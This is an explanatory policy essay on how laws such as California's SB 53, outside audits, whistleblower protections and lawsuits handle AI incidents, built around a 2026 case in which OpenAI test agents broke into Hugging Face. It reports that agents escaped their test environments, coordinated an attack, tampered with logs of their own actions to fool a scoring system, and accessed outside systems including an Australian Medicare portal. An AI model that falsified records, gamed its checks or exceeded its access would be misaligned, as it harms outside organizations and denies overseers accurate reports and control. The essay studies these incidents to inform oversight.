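The most relevant facts appeared on August 26. OpenAI had asked the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior, but excluded its own response to the incident from the study. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Forlini reports that the agents' efforts to fool the automated scoring system included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions".

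METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. They found that the models could already produce answers to any of the problems, but by a method that the scoring system might reject as cheating. The models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. Even a sincere report in July would therefore have described a theft of answers and left out much of the deception that might have made reporting compulsory.

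With these findings, the breach fits the deception category much better than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were fooling a scoring program, not the people responsible for security, and that the event did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But hundreds of agents coordinated an attack and falsified records without their developer noticing, and that is at least some evidence of a greater risk that models will escape control. The emergency office had announced its conclusion 16 days before the findings came out.

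This uncertainty also helps a developer that wants to hide something. The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, using logs that nobody else has. If the developer decides that its model was merely persistent, the state receives no evidence for challenging that decision.

Even a compulsory report could be very short. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 contained more information than the section requires.

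### What came out later

The public learned most of what it knows about that summer's incidents from companies that chose to disclose them. KQED reported that the day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. On July 28, OpenAI added that its agents had accessed accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident and a few more accounts during other tests.

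OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its test logs. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had found three cases of its models breaking into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside company running the tests had left a connection open. The organizations also had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Anthropic notified the organizations and stopped the tests. Meta also disclosed incidents of unauthorized access that summer.

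Guru said that one of Anthropic's incidents involved a model that was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models, so reporting that incident would have been voluntary even if someone had been hurt.

Anthropic's search is a good argument for telling the public, or at least other developers, about incidents. If OpenAI had instead filed a confidential report with the state, Anthropic might never have looked. The emergency office's anonymized annual totals would not have helped much.

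Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident.

A more serious case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the government agency responsible, 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model had opened public and non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

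Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations about two weeks after the notification. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may also have been affected. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used official emails and texts to trace the government's own delays.

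OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach eight days after the attack ended, when the victim had already gone to the police and the press. It took more than ten times as long to notify Australia of a separate breach. The difference looks bad, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI kept quiet on purpose, because the company may have taken weeks to notice the second breach. Lindsay said in August that outside specialists were helping it go through billions of agent actions. The delay was a deliberate failure if staff recognized the breach early and waited, but a monitoring failure if they didn't find it until September.

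SB 53 would have done little to help Australia even if the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident. The law lets state officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the organizations that a model has attacked. Arnold and Llerena want American authorities to share selected reports with close allies and, where appropriate, warn vulnerable companies.

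### Reporting before someone gets hurt

The most obvious fix is to require developers to report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. The Hugging Face breach would clearly count, and the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May might too. The May activity is the strongest case for requiring near-miss reports. OpenAI conceded in its August report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A near-miss report in the spring would have given officials a chance to ask about those signals before the agents attacked anyone, although a state emergency office might not have known what to ask.

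But "could have" is too loose for a legal duty, and the paper offers its definition only as a starting point. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change what officials believe about risk. They suggest including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Like the FRONTIER Act, they would also count loss of control and stolen model weights even if nobody is hurt.

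Even without the injury requirement, people might still disagree about what counts as "loss of control". Lindsay told legislators that this depends on several factors, including whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. OpenAI's agents were, in a sense, pursuing the objective they were given. A law that named the visible event, such as a model's unauthorized entry into someone else's computer system, would be less open to interpretation.

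OpenAI has proposed something close to this. In August, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. An incident would be serious if a model's conduct could breach an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

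This is an improvement, because a developer could apply the test without deciding whether the model was deceptive or whether a catastrophe had become more likely. The test would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one. But it is tailored to the kind of incident OpenAI had just had. It would probably not cover a model that escaped its test environment and only posted to GitHub, or one that falsified its logs without attacking an outsider.

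The monitoring duty may matter as much as the definition. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. No reporting rule could have made OpenAI disclose its role in the breach before July 19, when its own tool raised an alert.

### Models that the public cannot use

All the known intrusions that Snow described to legislators came from models that companies were training or testing internally. A transparency law focused on public releases would miss these models when they have the fewest safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers keep their best models for their own research.

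SB 53's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use give California some information about these models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what the summaries should include about internal deployments. They would ask what share of computing power goes to internal models, what staff would do if a model behaved worryingly, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. They also suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

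The question about fooling the monitors is the most useful one for preventing another Hugging Face breach. A summary that said only that OpenAI monitored its agents would have been true and reassuring. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A regulator would learn more from results like that than from a list of safeguards.

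An internal-use rule needs careful wording, though. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does important work for the developer, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, which arguably excludes a prototype that is only being tested. OpenAI's proposal covers such prototypes by explicitly naming training and evaluation.

Publishing all this information could help rivals and attackers, and might push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public a general summary and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Those recipients might then not share the details with anyone else. SB 53 restricts internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and its provision for sharing incident reports with other parts of government does not mention internal-use reports.

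Regular reports give staff less reason to rush an assessment before a launch than reports tied to a release do. But they are too slow for an emergency, and they need minimum standards. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only the assessments it chooses to make, it has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

### Power to ask questions

After OpenAI's first announcement, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no timeline. Members of Congress demanded records with little success. The company's 37-page report, released in August, still omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents.

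OpenAI deserves credit for publishing as much as it did. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which METR called "an excellent precedent". But a company that discloses voluntarily decides which questions to leave unanswered, and it invites more scrutiny than a competitor that discloses nothing.

Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and limited authority to write detailed reporting rules. SB 53's reporting section does not let California's emergency office demand further information or revise the definition of an incident, and it does not require developers to amend a report when they learn more. Requiring developers to answer follow-up questions would probably be more useful than a longer form, since nobody could have known in advance to ask whether agents had built their own message board.

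### How many reports are too many?

Broader reporting duties could make the important reports hard to find. Cybersecurity incidents are extremely common. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told the August hearing that it blocks almost 31 billion events a day. AI models also misbehave often in small ways, and METR has found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An office that received reports of every such attempt would need a large staff just to read them.

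The emergency office similarly told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. This is correct, since legislators wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophic risk. The theft of a company's customer list should not trigger the same procedure as a model escaping control.

Laws can set a threshold between reporting every incident and reporting almost none. Anthropic's review found three intrusions in 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000. A rule limited to unauthorized access to outsiders' systems would have produced three reports from that review, while a rule covering every attempt to cheat might have produced thousands. Arnold and Llerena also propose reducing the work by accepting a brief notice first and requiring a full report only once the emergency is over or officials request one.

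Sorting the reports will become harder. Ziosi and her coauthors expect AI incidents to grow more frequent and more serious. They list how incident information is handled among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Michael Chen, one of the coauthors, has since joined the emergency office that will sort the reports.

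## Can auditors and employees expose false claims?

An office that receives incident reports knows only what developers choose to write in them. To check whether a report is true, someone has to see the developer's records, and that person is usually an outside auditor or an employee.

### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for checking developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would read internal documents and logs, rerun tests, probe the models and interview staff. Each kind of evidence can expose a falsehood that the others would not.

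The developer that falsely claimed ten passes in its pathogen tests may have repeated the lie in internal documents, such as the release checklist. The test logs should show the real results, but if someone had edited them, an auditor could rerun the tests to see whether the safeguards still failed. If engineers had since repaired the safeguards, they would pass the rerun, and the auditor might learn about the earlier failures only by talking to the engineers.

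Auditors would also need to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Otherwise a developer could submit a cautious version for inspection and sell a different one. Records of computing power also help auditors detect secret training runs, because training a frontier model uses so much computing power that the records would have a noticeable gap.

The plan covers whole companies as well as single products. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models in the spring of 2026 would have learned nothing about the research prototype whose agents later broke into Hugging Face.

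### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far to trust an audit's conclusion. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Standard tests of this system found no glaring problems | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
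| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed large training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
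| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

A moderate-assurance audit would probably catch the false claim about the ten tests, because the auditor would repeat some of them. But an auditor at this level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the two lower levels may find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud.

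In January 2026 they thought only limited audits were achievable. They expected moderate ones to become feasible by the middle of the year and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. Several of the coauthors work for organizations that test AI models or promote auditing, so they have some interest in the idea's success. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. The harder problems are finding enough qualified auditors and persuading companies to give them access.

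Even a correct finding can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The plan therefore calls for conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and for new reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Good access doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to report whatever the client wants. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 a court-ordered program has required highly polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

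Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four features:

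- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks or so.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

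The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant was complying.

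The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, where honesty no longer lost them business. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell at the plants with reformed audits, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for readings many times over the limit, so honest audits gave other plants little reason to pollute less.

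The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. Part of the estimated drop in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They also introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors and the engineers checking them might have started to collude after more than two years.

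### Who would hire the auditors of AI developers

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets developers hire their own auditors. The federal FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose among licensed verifiers. Both arrangements share some features with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Rules about money | Who checks the auditor's work |
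|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant pays whatever price it negotiates | The regulator in theory, almost nobody in practice |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund pays a set fee, later with a bonus for accuracy | Independent engineers, who repeat 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the findings | Nobody has to repeat any of it |
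| FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed group | Verifiers must disclose their funding and avoid conflicts of interest | The Commerce Department, which can revoke licenses |

Under Illinois's rules, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, the arrangement that did the most obvious damage in Gujarat. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't offer a bonus for favorable findings. These restrictions are sensible, but an auditor can still hope to be rehired the next year, and a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the audit provisions don't limit how many years in a row the same auditor can serve.

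The Illinois audit does have an advantage for policing honesty. It covers every duty in the section of the law that bans false and misleading statements, so the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with that ban. This would require the auditor to consider whether the announcement about the ten pathogen tests was true. The FRONTIER Act's audit would cover only compliance with the developer's framework.

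The public will see less than the auditor, because the developer redacts the audit report before publishing it, and the attorney general gets a redacted copy too. The developer can also make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises without taking copies. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't begin until January 1, 2028, so nobody will know for some time how well this works.

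Federal licensing would be closer to the reformed system. Under the U.S. House bill, a Commerce Department official would have to find that a verifier is independent of the AI industry before licensing it. The official would also have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

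However, an auditor in Gujarat could expect a re-check within weeks, while a verifier's mistake about catastrophic risk might not be discovered for years, or until after a catastrophe. The largest developers would still choose their own verifiers. Fathom, an organization that promotes this approach, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods. But competition will improve the methods only if developers prefer rigorous verifiers to lenient ones. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the federal draft from June also included a liability shield for verifiers, which would have removed another reason for them to be careful.

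A government could copy the Gujarat reforms more directly by collecting a fee from every large developer, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. Auditors also need time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. Repeating the tests would be harder than measuring smoke twice, because two honest, skilled teams trying to break a model's safeguards may get different results. Results from a fixed set of tests on the same version of a model are much easier to compare. Regulators could also treat it as a warning sign if auditors began selling the annual Illinois audit for far less than the $300,000 or so that even a limited one should cost.

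### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach, which they otherwise had no legal right to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They had originally agreed to two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They received the agents' transcripts and the contents of the message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask staff for data.

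OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. This left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. Within those dates, the investigators agreed to answer seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
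- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the hacking test itself had encouraged them to misbehave, a question OpenAI asked them to add.

The two sides agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. The investigators also did not look into how training had produced the behavior or whether it was part of a wider pattern. These limits kept the study focused on what the models did, so it could reveal little about the company's conduct, including whether staff had missed or ignored earlier warnings.

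The study was careful within its limits. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so relying on them would have meant trusting the company's judgment of what was relevant. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. An auditor at any developer could use the same kind of check to detect missing records.

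The team corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked. It also described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI had left out of its report. Researchers had told each agent to break into its target through one particular flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure. These instructions make it harder to argue that the agents were only doing as they were told.

The transcript review was the weakest part of the method. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. One summarized an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR says it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.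 Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published study. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of the main model's training and use. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement is good practice for any audit that the public can read only in part.

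METR took no fee, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Refusing payment removes the conflict of interest that corrupted auditors in Gujarat, but METR still has another because it needs companies to keep inviting it. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

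The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication and did not check its claims, so the study is also not an endorsement of OpenAI's version of events. OpenAI says in the report that it engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

### What employees can reveal

The tools that Brundage and colleagues list for the highest level of assurance include bounties for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Even an auditor who can inspect everything may not know where to look, but an employee often does.

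*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that became public between 1996 and 2004. In its breakdown of who exposed them, employees accounted for 17%, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for policing such fraud, for 7%. Journalists and regulators from outside finance accounted for 13% each.

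Speaking up often damages employees' careers. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. When a company defrauds the government, as often happens in health care, federal law lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

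These figures cover only financial fraud that was discovered, but they suggest that a regime relying on auditors alone would miss many false claims. They also suggest that the remedies in SB 53 are weak, since a whistleblower gets no share of any penalty. Even a 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, probably much less than many senior researchers hold in company stock.

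### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can use that stock to keep people quiet, as OpenAI did. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to give up was about 85% of his family's net worth.

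OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Altman may have signed them without reading closely, which would make his denial mistaken but sincere. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

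In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism and to create anonymous channels for reporting concerns. The following month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

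A promise not to criticize a company suppresses true statements as well as false ones. It also makes silence misleading, because outsiders may assume that former employees who say nothing have no complaints. An auditor who read OpenAI's standard contracts could easily have found the non-disparagement clause.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53 addresses part of the open letter. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to block covered employees' reports that the law protects, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully prevent them.

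But the law covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds general scoring software and notices that it counts failures as passes might not qualify. The METR and Redwood researchers who worked at OpenAI that summer would not qualify because they were outsiders. The law is less clear about people who report a problem after leaving. Illinois defines covered employees in the same words.

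The law also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements.

Internal reports can be useful even if they never reach the government. In Illinois, large developers must give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' disclosures, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. If a false statement later comes to light, those officers and directors will find it harder to claim that nobody told them.

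### False reports and leaked secrets

Whistleblowers can be wrong or dishonest. A researcher who sees two failed tests may not know that another team has since fixed the safeguards, and an employee with a grudge may invent a problem. False accusations waste investigators' time and can ruin a colleague's reputation. If one becomes public, the company may not be able to rebut it without revealing confidential methods.

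SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. This covers reasonable mistakes but not made-up claims, much as the law's good-faith exemption does for developers. Large rewards might tempt more people to make weak accusations, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no evidence that stronger financial incentives had led to more frivolous suits.

Leaks are a more serious worry in AI than in most industries. Evidence that a safeguard fails may also show an attacker how to defeat it, and a document about a training method may be very valuable to a competitor. This is a good reason to send reports to officials who can keep them confidential. The Illinois General Assembly exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

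Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to get rid of a critic. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said that he had removed sensitive information from a planning document and shared it with outside researchers for feedback. He also said that OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

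If a similar case arose under SB 53, a covered employee would first have to show that a protected report contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Warning someone with authority over the employee about a catastrophic risk could qualify as a protected report, but sharing a document with outside researchers would not.

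## What can investigators and courts do afterwards?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other intrusions by its AI agents. The outside researchers who studied the breach that summer saw only the records OpenAI agreed to show them. A court can order a company to hand over records it would rather withhold, make its employees answer questions under oath, and tell it to change how it works. But a court acts after the event, and the state has to prove its case first.

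### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two old areas of law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against a danger that affects a whole community, such as a polluted river. The defendants are the company OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

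Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure environments, and ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". Bonta alleges that it instead used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. The state has not yet proved any of these allegations.

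The words "ignored or missed" leave open whether staff knowingly allowed the breach or made a mistake. Bonta doesn't have to decide which yet, because a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending to deceive anyone.

Bonta's objection that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting with its models is the weaker part of the complaint, because a developer that tested a model's hacking ability with its filters on would publish a falsely reassuring result. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI removed one protection without making sure that the others, the closed environment and the monitoring, would hold.

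The complaint also reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. The cases could range from an agent that briefly reached the internet to the swarm that, according to the complaint, gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that at a press conference Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Listeners could easily have thought that there were 79 similar attacks.

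Another dispute concerns how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both statements could be accurate, because OpenAI's own alert came after Hugging Face's announcement, but they give very different impressions of how well the monitoring worked. A court can order OpenAI to produce its internal messages from that week, which would probably settle the matter.

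### The subpoena

In September, California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. At the end of that month, it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents".

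OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, however, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to share information (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He added that since the breach, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

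A company can send investigators a lot of material without including what they asked for. It can also have good reasons to withhold something, because a full list of 80 escapes would describe security flaws that an attacker could use. A judge normally decides such disputes. California can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and a company that defies the court's order risks being held in contempt. Bonta's lawsuit partly continues the investigation, because it gave him access to discovery, the stage in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses.

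According to Headwaters Wire, the state is seeking not only documents but also an injunction against the alleged practices, the surrender of profits made from them, abatement (removal) of the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The injunction could matter most, because a judge could, for example, order OpenAI to monitor its test environments continuously and then punish it for failing to do so, even if OpenAI had never made a binding promise about monitoring.

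### Why use older laws?

California has a law written for frontier AI developers, SB 53, but Attorney General Bonta based his biggest case against one on laws much older than the industry. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and his opening summary of the allegations doesn't mention it either. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also describes the case as one about consumer protection and public nuisance.

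The facts of the breach suggest why. The state's emergency office had already said that the attack fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI allegedly failed to follow, had not plausibly created duties under SB 53 since May, when OpenAI named a different document as its legal framework. Bonta would also have had to show that OpenAI's assurances about its test environments concerned catastrophic risk, and then overcome the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

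SB 53 could still be relevant. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" practices, so California can prove a violation of that law by showing a breach of another statute.

| | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state has to show** | A practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | A substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares | A missing document or report, a broken framework, or a false statement about catastrophic risk |
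| **Does a sincere mistake excuse a false statement?** | No | The claim doesn't depend on a statement | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| **Does the risk have to be catastrophic?** | No | No, but it must affect many people | For most duties, yes |
| **Money** | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus profits | The cost of removing the danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **Orders to change conduct** | Yes | Yes | None in its penalty section |

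The older law's penalties are small per violation, but they add up when a company commits many violations. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 for hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted each misleading communication, such as a brochure, as a separate violation and found about 275,000. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million. The total in the OpenAI case could also be large if a judge counted every reader of a misleading safety page as a violation, but not if the judge counted only the pages.

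General deception law also covers statements a company makes outside its advertising. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed over what Nike had said about conditions in its suppliers' factories, partly in press releases and letters. That decision should help the state if OpenAI argues that its blog posts and technical reports were contributions to public debate.

The older law can't easily force a company to disclose information. Under SB 53, the state can penalize a large developer for a missing framework or report without showing that anyone was deceived. The documents SB 53 makes public also give investigators more statements to check. The two laws work best together, because the older one can punish false claims that SB 53 does not cover.

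### The nuisance claim

Public nuisance law could protect people who never read OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI's agents could harm a hospital network, for example, even if its operators never relied on the company's blog. Barmann reports that the complaint raises the possibility of agents interfering with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions.

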